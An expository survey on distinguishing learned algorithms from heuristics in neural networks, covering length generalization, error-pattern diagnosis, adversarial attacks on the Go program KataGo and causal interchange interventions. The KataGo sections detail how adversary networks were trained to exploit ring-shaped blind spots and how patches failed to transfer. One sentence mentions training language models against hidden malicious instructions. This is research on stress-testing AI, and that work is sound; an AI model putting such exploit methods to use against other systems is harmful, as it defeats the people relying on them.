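Ten networks trained on the same data in the same order, but from different starting weights, all performed perfectly within the training range and differed widely beyond it. Changing the order of the data also changed the outcome. A network with about ten times as many parameters was no more reliable. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites growing evidence that model size and the number of training examples often do not determine whether a network generalizes to longer inputs.

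In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with hundreds of seeds. They trained networks on reversed sums of up to 35 digits, with index hints, and tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, so an average of 50% may describe hardly any of the networks. One-layer networks scored perfectly within the training range but never generalised beyond it. With eight attention heads per layer, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers.

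Testing a network trained from one random seed gives evidence about that network, not about the architecture or the task. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that reliable extrapolation to much longer inputs remains difficult, even with careful tuning.

Training on other tasks can also affect the result. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks learned reversed addition up to length 16 alongside two related tasks up to length 32, one that ignored carries and one that produced only the carries. Some of the networks, trained from five random seeds, then added well at lengths 17 to 32, but accuracy stayed low beyond 32. Someone who knew only the training limit for addition would overestimate how far those networks had extrapolated.

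### Right steps, wrong positions

A network may have learned to add digits and still fail because it picks the wrong ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained without index hints on numbers of up to 10 digits. On 11-digit numbers, the networks often summed digits next to the correct ones, which suggests that they could still add two digits but had trouble finding the right pair.

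Finding the digits is part of addition as a whole, so these networks had not learned a method that works at every length. But their failure does not show that they used a collection of heuristics within the training range, because an adding machine that carries correctly but has a fixed number of columns would also fail on longer numbers.

Index hints and randomised positions are the usual controls for unfamiliar positions. If networks extrapolate only with these controls, unfamiliar positions caused at least part of the failure. If they still fail, there must be another cause. Liu and colleagues shifted the positions at random during training, so that training covered every position in the test. This improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not make it perfect, and neither did removing the position encodings. Together with the errors on unusual counts, this suggests that the method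 the parity networks learned was also at fault.

These controls are weak evidence about the original network because they require training a new one, which may learn a different method. The new network's success only shows what training can produce under better conditions.

New tokens cause similar trouble. Even a network that had learned a perfect procedure for addition might fail on longer numbers if they needed index hints that never appeared in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues avoided this by giving each sum a randomly chosen run of consecutive hints from a fixed list of 102, so that short sums also used the later hints. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, which extends C-RASP to growing vocabularies and begins to cover such cases in theory.

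### Heuristics that keep working

Heuristics can also pass a length test. The rules described earlier for 20-digit sums use only a digit's own column and the next two. If a network applied them at every position, it would still get about 80% of random 50-digit sums completely right, because long carries are rare.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that networks given index hints generalised to longer random sums whether they wrote the first or the last digit first. The researchers then tested sums in which a carry runs through the whole number, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. On 50-digit sums like this, networks that wrote the first digit first did not generalise at all, while most of those that wrote the last digit first were perfect once the training limit was above 40 digits.

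The hard sums also contained longer carries than any in training, so they tested two kinds of extrapolation. A second experiment made long carries common in the training data by choosing the length of the carry first and then a sum to match. With this training data, networks that wrote the first digit first also generalised to the hard sums. These networks could therefore learn a better method, but random training sums had rarely required it.

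### Unfamiliar inputs of the same length

Researchers can make inputs unfamiliar without making them longer, for example by shifting the inputs of a regression problem or changing the shape of a graph. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, changed the shape of graphs in a task where networks had to identify which points, or nodes, were connected by a path. Two-layer transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs with 20 nodes, but scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

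An algorithm for this task uses a matrix A with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and 1s on its diagonal. The entries of Aᵏ count the walks of *k* steps between two nodes, so a positive entry means they are connected. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can add up the powers of A up to exponent 3ᴸ, and that, with non-negative weights, it fails on some graphs with paths longer than 3ᴸ steps. Two layers can cover nine steps, the length of a ten-node chain, so a lack of layers did not cause the failure.

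The competing heuristic is to call two nodes connected if both have many edges. This often works on random graphs but fails on graphs made of two separate, densely connected groups. In the simplified transformer, the weights split into a part that computes powers of A and a part that uses each node's number of edges, and a trained network can contain both.

Longer training examples had helped with addition, but here graphs with paths of more than nine steps encouraged the heuristic, because the algorithm could not solve them in two layers. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, ordinary two-layer transformers succeeded on the chains as well.

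Testing on longer inputs can fail to distinguish a general algorithm from a heuristic. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify the strings correctly by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two numbers, and both rules would also work on longer strings of the same sort.

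All the networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. Some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule on strings such as "())(()", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested. The number of layers, weight decay and the random seed all influenced which rule a network followed.

A small group of one-layer networks accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it would accept half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic was left over from early training and that the networks suppressed it only on familiar inputs. If so, a failure on unfamiliar inputs can reveal a heuristic that has no visible effect on the network's answers to familiar ones.

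### Looking for the program

A more direct check is to look for a short program inside networks that pass. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method rewrites a small trained transformer as a long program in a version of RASP, then removes or simplifies parts, provided the program still gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the method cut the program from more than 16 million lines to three, which count how often each letter occurs and pick the letter with the highest count.

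The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. The method found short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks generalised, and for none of the three on which they failed. Among formal languages, it found short programs for nine of the 14 on which networks generalised, and for none of the other three.

These results support the view that a network that extrapolates has learned an algorithm, at least for small transformers trained on a single task. The five languages for which the method found no short program leave room for doubt, although the method can also miss a program that exists, for example because it simplifies the network's normalisation step. A program that meets the 90% threshold may also still differ from the network on the rare inputs where an algorithm and a good heuristic disagree.

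## Reading the method from the pattern of errors

A network that relies on a heuristic gives a wrong answer wherever the heuristic disagrees with the algorithm. For each candidate method, researchers can therefore predict which inputs the network will get wrong, and often what it will answer instead. An accuracy score shows neither, since two networks that each get 80% of their sums right may fail on different sums, or give different wrong answers to the same sums.

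### Bugs in children's subtraction

Researchers first developed this kind of diagnosis with schoolchildren. VanLehn (1985), in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, traces the work to studies that John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published in 1978. An earlier report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes a pupil whose teacher had thought for much of the school year that the mistakes were random. For 2975 + 1828, the pupil wrote 3191 instead of 4803. Whenever a column came to 10 or more, the pupil wrote the 1 that should have been carried and forgot the other digit. So 5 + 8 = 13 gave 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. The pupil made the same mistake in multiplication.

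Brown and colleagues call a small fault in an otherwise correct procedure a bug. One common subtraction bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. With another, which VanLehn calls Always-Borrow-Left, the pupil borrows from the leftmost column instead of the next one. The two bugs lead to these answers:

| Problem | Correct | Smaller from larger | Always-Borrow-Left |
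|---|---|---|---|
| 365 − 142 | 223 | 223 | 223 |
| 65 − 19 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 365 − 109 | 256 | 264 | 166 |
| 523 − 187 | 336 | 464 | 246 |

Both bugs get the last two problems wrong, but they give different answers, so they can be told apart by the digits and not by whether the answers are marked right or wrong. Always-Borrow-Left still gives the right answer to 65 − 19 because the next column is also the leftmost. VanLehn thinks the bug arises from problems like this one. The textbooks in the study introduced borrowing with two-digit problems only, so the examples fitted both the correct rule and the faulty one.

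With the help of a diagnostic program, researchers found 76 subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, accept a bug only if it reproduces a pupil's answers to an entire test, and they treat careless mistakes separately, as "slips". But such programs failed to diagnose about 50% of children, according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992).

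### The same procedure for networks

To identify a network's method from its errors, a researcher writes each candidate method as a program that returns an answer for every input, including the wrong answers the method would produce, and compares the program's answers with the network's.

A simple model shows how much one answer can reveal. Suppose the network follows program *h* except for occasional slips, which have probability ε and land on each of the K other possible answers equally often. Then the network's answer to input *x* is *h*(*x*) with probability 1 − ε, and any particular other answer has probability ε/K. If two programs predict different answers and the network gives the first program's answer, the odds in favour of the first program go up by a factor of

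(1 − ε)K / ε.

With a slip rate of 5% and 1,000 possible answers, an answer that only one of the programs predicts multiplies the odds in favor of that program by about 19,000. For a yes-or-no question, the factor is only 19. Inputs on which the programs agree leave the odds unchanged. Real slips tend to be near misses, so 19,000 is too high in practice, but an unusual wrong number is still much better evidence than a wrong "yes".

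The programs usually have settings, such as the slip rate or the weight of each rule. The researcher fits these to some of the network's answers and then compares the programs on the rest, especially the wrong ones. The separate answers are needed because a flexible set of rules can be fitted to almost anything. Brown and VanLehn make this point about earlier work that reproduced bugs by editing a model of correct subtraction. In their view, the edits succeeded mostly because the modelling language was so expressive.

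Brown and colleagues built a held-out test into BUGGY, a game in which teachers diagnose a simulated pupil and then predict its answers to five new problems. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and guessed that the pupil added the carry back into the column it came from, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3, with the 1 from 17 written in front. The pupil answered 15 to 18 + 6 and 23 to 43 + 79, as this rule predicts, and the team announced that it had found the bug. The first new problem was 21 + 39. The team's rule gives 51, but the pupil answered 15. Adding up all the digits gives 15, and it also gives the pupil's answers to the three earlier problems, so the problems the team had chosen could not distinguish the two rules.

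### Word overlap instead of inference

In many language tasks the only answers are yes and no, so a single error reveals little about a model's method, and researchers need large groups of inputs on which a heuristic always fails. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such groups for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models answered "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In MNLI, a widely used training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it.

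Their test set, HANS, targets this rule and two narrower versions, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical part of it. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates on which it works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. In one example where the rule fails, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that a model couldn't reject the second sentence just for being odd.

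"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, after training them on MNLI. All scored well on MNLI's own test set. The paper then used HANS, a dataset that checks whether models rely on simple rules, such as assuming that a sentence entails any sentence made up of its words. The models were nearly always right on examples where the rules work, but where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have given 50%, so confusion cannot explain the result.

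However, word overlap alone does not explain the finer breakdown. BERT got 0% on sentences that swap subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". A model that used only the overlap rule would have scored 0% on both. BERT must also have used some other information, but not enough to get most of these pairs right.

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. Earlier work found that the same version of BERT did well on a task that requires telling subjects from objects, and adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. The errors are therefore evidence about the rule a model learned, but not about what it could learn from other data.

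### When likely answers come out right more often

Errors can also depend on something that a correct procedure would ignore. The cipher rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the text is, so a program that follows them should do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. The paper attributes this kind of pattern to the models' original task of predicting the next word.

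GPT-4's 13% accuracy on unlikely sequences suggests that it did some decoding, because guessing would almost never produce such a sequence word for word. A sound but noisy decoder could show the same gap. Suppose the decoded letters favour a rare word over a common one by 3 to 1, but the common word is ten times as likely in that context. The common word is then the better bet, though it will sometimes be wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* calls it remarkable that next-word predictors can do rot-13 at all.

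### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

The HANS and rot-13 scores are for models from 2019 and 2023. Sasaki and colleagues applied the whole procedure to newer models in their study of quantities with units. They tested whether seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families compared the exact quantities or combined heuristics such as "pick the larger number".

Accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger than the other and fell sharply when they were close. That alone is weak evidence of a heuristic, because a model that converted both quantities to metres and compared them with a little noise would also fail mainly on close pairs. But noise should cause errors in both directions, while a heuristic should bias the answer towards, for example, the quantity with the larger unit.

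To separate the two accounts, Sasaki and colleagues used surrogate models, each a weighted sum of a few cues, to predict how strongly the language model preferred one answer to the other. They measured this preference as the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. They fitted the weights on 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. The scores below are R² values, the share of the variation in preferences that the surrogate predicted, for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close pairs, the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

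| Cues in the surrogate | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the two lengths (log scale) | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Size of the number difference and of the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The exact difference hardly varies among close pairs, so its score of 0.022 is partly a result of selecting those pairs. The last surrogate's score of 0.763 is much harder to explain by noise. When two close lengths have different metric units, the larger number always goes with the smaller unit, so this surrogate's inputs identify which side has the larger unit but not which length is greater. It still predicted most of the variation in the model's preferences. The low score for the sizes of the differences also suggests that the model relied on coarse cues rather than just weighting the two differences unequally.

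Sasaki and colleagues then looked for the cues inside the model. They searched the activations for parts that represented the number difference and the unit difference, replaced each with its value from another question, and predicted the new answer. The model gave the predicted answer in 88–96% of cases, depending on the layer and the random seed (chance was 50%). The same test on parts that represented the two converted lengths had a lower success rate, though still above chance.

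This check supports only part of the heuristic account. The predicted answers came from an exact sum of the two swapped differences, and such a sum is a correct way to compare lengths. The swaps are therefore evidence that the model handles numbers and units separately, while the evidence that it combines them crudely comes from the surrogates. Sasaki and colleagues say that neither method identifies a unique mechanism.

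The result also applies only to models that answer without reasoning first. In a sample output, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm, compared it with 46.431 mm, and chose correctly.

### When errors mislead

Noise can make a general algorithm's errors look like those of a heuristic. If the carrying machine from the beginning loses a random tenth of the carries out of the last column, it gets 450 of the 10,000 two-digit sums wrong, always by 10. The heuristic "never carry from the last column" predicts all 450 wrong answers exactly, but it also predicts errors on 4,050 sums that the machine gets right. Comparing only the machine's errors would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about its method, so the test also has to count false alarms, where the heuristic predicts an error that the machine doesn't make.

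A teacher can give a pupil the same problem again to see whether the mistake recurs. Repeating the problem doesn't help with a network that always outputs its most probable token, because it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Researchers can instead change the wording or use similar numbers, but a different answer might then be due to the new prompt.

One method can also produce several error patterns. VanLehn reproduces a test on which a pupil first borrowed without reducing any other column, then borrowed correctly on two problems, and later switched to the bug Always-Borrow-Left. In VanLehn's account, the pupil followed one incomplete procedure throughout, got stuck at the same step each time and improvised different ways around it. A diagnosis based on a single stable bug would have missed this.

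Conversely, different methods can make identical errors. VanLehn notes that if a program simulates human problem solving, one can usually rewrite it for a quite different kind of machine and get equally accurate predictions. A lookup table of a pupil's answers, including the wrong ones, would match that pupil on every problem in the table. VanLehn calls bugs a notation for systematic errors, not an explanation of them.

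A more practical difficulty is that strong models make few mistakes. A network with 99.9% accuracy gets about five answers wrong in 5,000, too few to fit a set of rules and still hold some errors back for testing. Log-probabilities help because a model can give extra probability to a heuristic's answer even when its final answer is right. Another remedy is to generate many inputs on which a suspected heuristic fails, like those that make up half of HANS. If the model gets those right, it is probably not relying on that heuristic, but it may be using one that nobody has thought of. Finding the errors that such a heuristic causes takes a search that does not start from a guess about the rule.

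## Searching for inputs that defeat a strong model

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If a network fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independently drawn inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that *n* clean tests leave open at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

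Suppose a network adds 20-digit numbers correctly unless a carry has to pass through six or more neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. About 6 in every million random sums need such a carry, so the network would most likely pass 10,000 random tests. Someone who suspects a problem with carries can expose the failure by testing a row of twenty 9s plus 1. If no one suspects a particular weakness, a program can search for one by trying inputs, keeping those that make the network do worse, and varying them further. This adversarial search doesn't estimate how common failures are, but it can find ones that random tests would almost never hit.

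### An opponent trained to beat one program

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, and much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive.

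KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary started with random weights, played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then versions that searched more.

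The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness.

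This second attack starts with a small group of the adversary's stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones form a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, even a player with a few months' experience might have found the moves to save the ring.

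| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. The adversary ranked as a novice on a public server, so it does not win by being better at Go.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A person could hardly do this if the attack depended on an exact sequence of moves. The failure covers a class of positions, so it is more informative about KataGo's method than a single odd mistake would be.

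Ordinary play is unlikely to reveal the weakness. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. At that rate, it would take about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Matches against professionals are far shorter. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, won all 20 games against four top players, but as Wang and colleagues point out, that record only puts its win rate above about 83%.

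### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation starts from the fact that KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, the network could pass partial counts from stone to stone. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own to the north would pass a count of four to the west.

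This works if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty then reaches each stone by only one route. In a ring, the counts can go around and be added again, so three liberties look like six or nine and a group in danger looks safe. Small rings cause no trouble, since a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu is more than 70% confident that this mechanism, together with the rarity of large rings in training, is the main reason for the failure.

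The best evidence for this explanation comes from editing positions. Wu reports that the misjudgement consistently disappears when an edit breaks the ring, even if the group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, only one of which had a complete ring. A few channels in layer 26 differed strongly (a channel holds one number for each point on the board), while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. When the ring was already broken, changing another stone produced no unusual difference in those channels.

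Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. But the versions with and without this training began to diverge around layer 21, so the error may start before layer 26. Comparing activations also doesn't show that these channels count liberties.

If Wu is right, the count is an algorithm for tree-shaped groups and a heuristic for Go as a whole. The network would use the same steps on a huge variety of groups, making its method far more general than a list of shapes, but it would still fail on a simple kind of position.

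A Go network can contain a general algorithm or a collection of heuristics. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes small networks for 9 × 9 Go that were not trained. Instead, the language model Claude constructed their weights with code. Some versions detected groups with one liberty left by using a fixed list of shapes of one to three stones. Others passed liberty marks along a chain, one step per layer. This method also works on shapes outside the list, up to a length that depends on the number of layers.

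### The case for a missing concept

One could draw a stronger conclusion from the attack, that KataGo had no general concept of a living group. The argument runs as follows:

1. A player who has the concept judges a group by whether the opponent can capture it, whatever its shape.
2. Closing a ring need not affect that. In the pairs that Wang and colleagues compared, the change left the status of every group and the best next move the same.
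3. KataGo's evaluation can nevertheless change dramatically when the ring closes.
4. The error is not a slip or a lack of time. A person can bring it about at will, and in five positions that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.
5. So KataGo's network tracks something that usually goes along with being alive but comes apart from it on large rings.

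The experiments support the middle steps well. The first step is doubtful because it allows no gaps, and a sound procedure can have a local fault, as the carrying machine with only two columns does.

A network can also contain a sound procedure and still fail because another part of the network overrides it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied Leela, a chess network, on puzzles where intermediate layers found the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked normally on these puzzles, but a learned preference for safe moves overrode it. Weakening that preference recovered most of the correct answers. The same might be true of KataGo, although the activation comparisons give no sign that it evaluates rings correctly at an earlier stage.

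People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from one bad move that a professional lacks the concept of a living group. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) allows for this by calling a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. KataGo fails this test, since amateurs can defend against the ring attack virtually every time. That makes its blind spot unusual, but the comparison with people is still uneven. The adversary trained for about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats, which is impossible to do with a human player.

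A third reply is that more search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the decisive mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against more search set deeper traps, with an average of 8.4 moves between the last chance to escape and the capture, up from 6.4. Search can make up for the network's bad judgement by looking far enough ahead to find the capture, so better play by the whole program doesn't show that the network's own judgement was sound.

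### Whether a patch carries over to new cases

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about these attacks, describes two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the relevant concepts, with one or two bugs that extra training could remove, or it may have so many faults that someone can always train a new adversary to find another.

The two possibilities predict different results when developers train the network on its known failures. If the fault is local, the training should also fix related cases that were not in the training data. If the network is learning rules for particular shapes, a slightly different attack should still work.

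KataGo's developers tried such a patch in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. Five months later, the old adversary won none of 400 games against a version with 1,600 visits. The 3/*n* rule puts its chance of winning a game below 0.75%, but that bound holds only for the adversary as it was then. After further training, the adversary won 188 of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

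Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this patch and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly.

| Defended network | New attack | Network's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the network's |
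|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ring, many stones nearly captured | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the transformer was trained only briefly. The transformer also lost 2.5% of games, with 512 visits, to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. This result is evidence against the part of Wu's account that depends on passing counts between neighbours, but not against the part about rare training data, because the transformer also learned from its own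 games.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The attack involves no ring of stones, so it points to a separate fault.

The nine rounds are the most direct test of transfer. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but the next adversary usually found another ring that worked, at least against KataGo with low search. The rings differed in size, in position and in the shape of the group inside. A person can deal with all of them by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured, but KataGo's training did not produce anything that general.

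There was some transfer, since new attacks needed more computing than before. The best one won 59% of games against the nine-round network with 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original adversary against the original KataGo. Overall, though, the results look more like a growing stock of partial rules for rings than a single bug. Tony Wang, first author on the original attack paper, notes that targeted measures did stop opponents from consistently beating top programs with two older weaknesses, a difficult opening sequence and a basic capturing tactic called a ladder. KataGo's fix for ladders was a hand-written module that feeds its result to the network, so it is not evidence that the network learned the idea.

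Testing a network only against old attacks cannot show whether a new attack would defeat it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on a set of 24 games, but did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. Training against an attacker that also learns may transfer better in other fields. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained this way became steadily more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in their input, as measured on held-out tests.

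Even a patch that transfers perfectly would not show that the original network already had the general procedure, because enough new examples can teach a network a concept it lacked. If a handful of examples fixes every kind of ring, most of the procedure was probably there already. A fix that takes millions of games may have built it from scratch.

### When a search finds nothing

A successful search proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that a particular method, with a particular budget and starting point, found none. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without searching more than its opponent. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on this number, but a failed attack gives no lower limit, because another way of training might have worked.

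Their own experiments show that a failure to find a strong adversary can be misleading. They trained two separate adversaries against the nine-round network, and both stalled, winning 4% and 5% of games when the network used 4,096 visits. Those results suggested that the network was safe with enough search, but the adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

Progress can also come suddenly. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against KataGo with high search. Another adversary started from a copy of KataGo's weights and did not improve in 50 million training steps, although adversaries with other starting points had clearly improved by then.

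The inputs that the searcher may use matter as much as the budget. Wang and colleagues' adversary built its rings only on boards of 12 × 12 or larger, so a search confined to 9 × 9 games would probably have missed them. The adversary also had to reach every position through legal play against KataGo. Without that restriction, Wang and colleagues could set up positions by hand. In one of these, Black can always win by answering each threat with an obvious connecting move, but KataGo, playing Black against itself, lost 40% of the time.

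## Swapping internal values to test a proposed algorithm

Searching for failures can show that a network's method breaks down, but not what the network computes when it succeeds. To test that, researchers can swap a value inside the network, such as the carry in the carrying machine. In a trained network, they first have to find where the value is stored.

### From an algorithm to a prediction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network computes *x* + *y* first and then adds *z*.

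1. Write the algorithm as a graph of variables. Arrows lead from *x* and *y* to S = *x* + *y*, and from S and *z* to the output.
2. Choose an alignment map, which says which part of the activations stands for S.
3. Run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and save the value of that part.
4. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but replace the part with its saved value and let the later layers continue from there.
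5. Make the same change in the algorithm. S goes from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.
6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

Steps 3 and 4 are the interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables always gives the same outcome as translating the change first and making it in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory for many kinds of change. Tests mostly use swaps because a swapped value, unlike an arbitrary set of activations, has a known meaning, which is the value the algorithm computes for that variable on the source input.

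Real networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set D of pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which N(*b*, part from *s*) = A(*b*, variable from *s*)) / (number of pairs in D)

where N is the network's output after the swap and A is the algorithm's. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy. With different inputs the two can come apart. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports language models with excellent accuracy on a task and very low IIA for the algorithm that had been proposed for it.

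The pairs have to be chosen with care. For the base (1, 2, 3), the source (4, 5, 6) is a poor choice, because it raises all three numbers by the same amount:

| What the swapped part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| *x* | 9 | 10 |
| *y* | 9 | 13 |
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 17 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 14 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 18 |

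An output of 12 fits two hypotheses, while an output of 17 fits only one in the table.

Swapping is also a stricter test than reading information out of the activations. Geiger and colleagues trained classifiers to recover one variable of a logical inference task from BERT's activations. The classifiers succeeded at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. The other locations contained the information, but the network apparently did not use it there.

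### Finding the right directions

A variable need not sit in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny network as an example. It takes two inputs that are 0 or 1 and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

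and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This is right for all four inputs. Now take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If h₁ stood for the first input, swapping it should change the answer to "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the sum of 1.54 is too small. The swap fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. Turning the coordinates back by 20° separates them again, and every swap along the new axes succeeds.

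Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. For a vector of activations *h*, it looks for a matrix R whose *k* columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The swap replaces only the part of *h* that lies in those *k* directions:

new *h* = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R to bring the outputs after the swap as close as possible to those the algorithm predicts. The researcher still chooses the layer and usually the number of directions, *k*, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns *k* as well. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used DAS on the language model Llama and concluded that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

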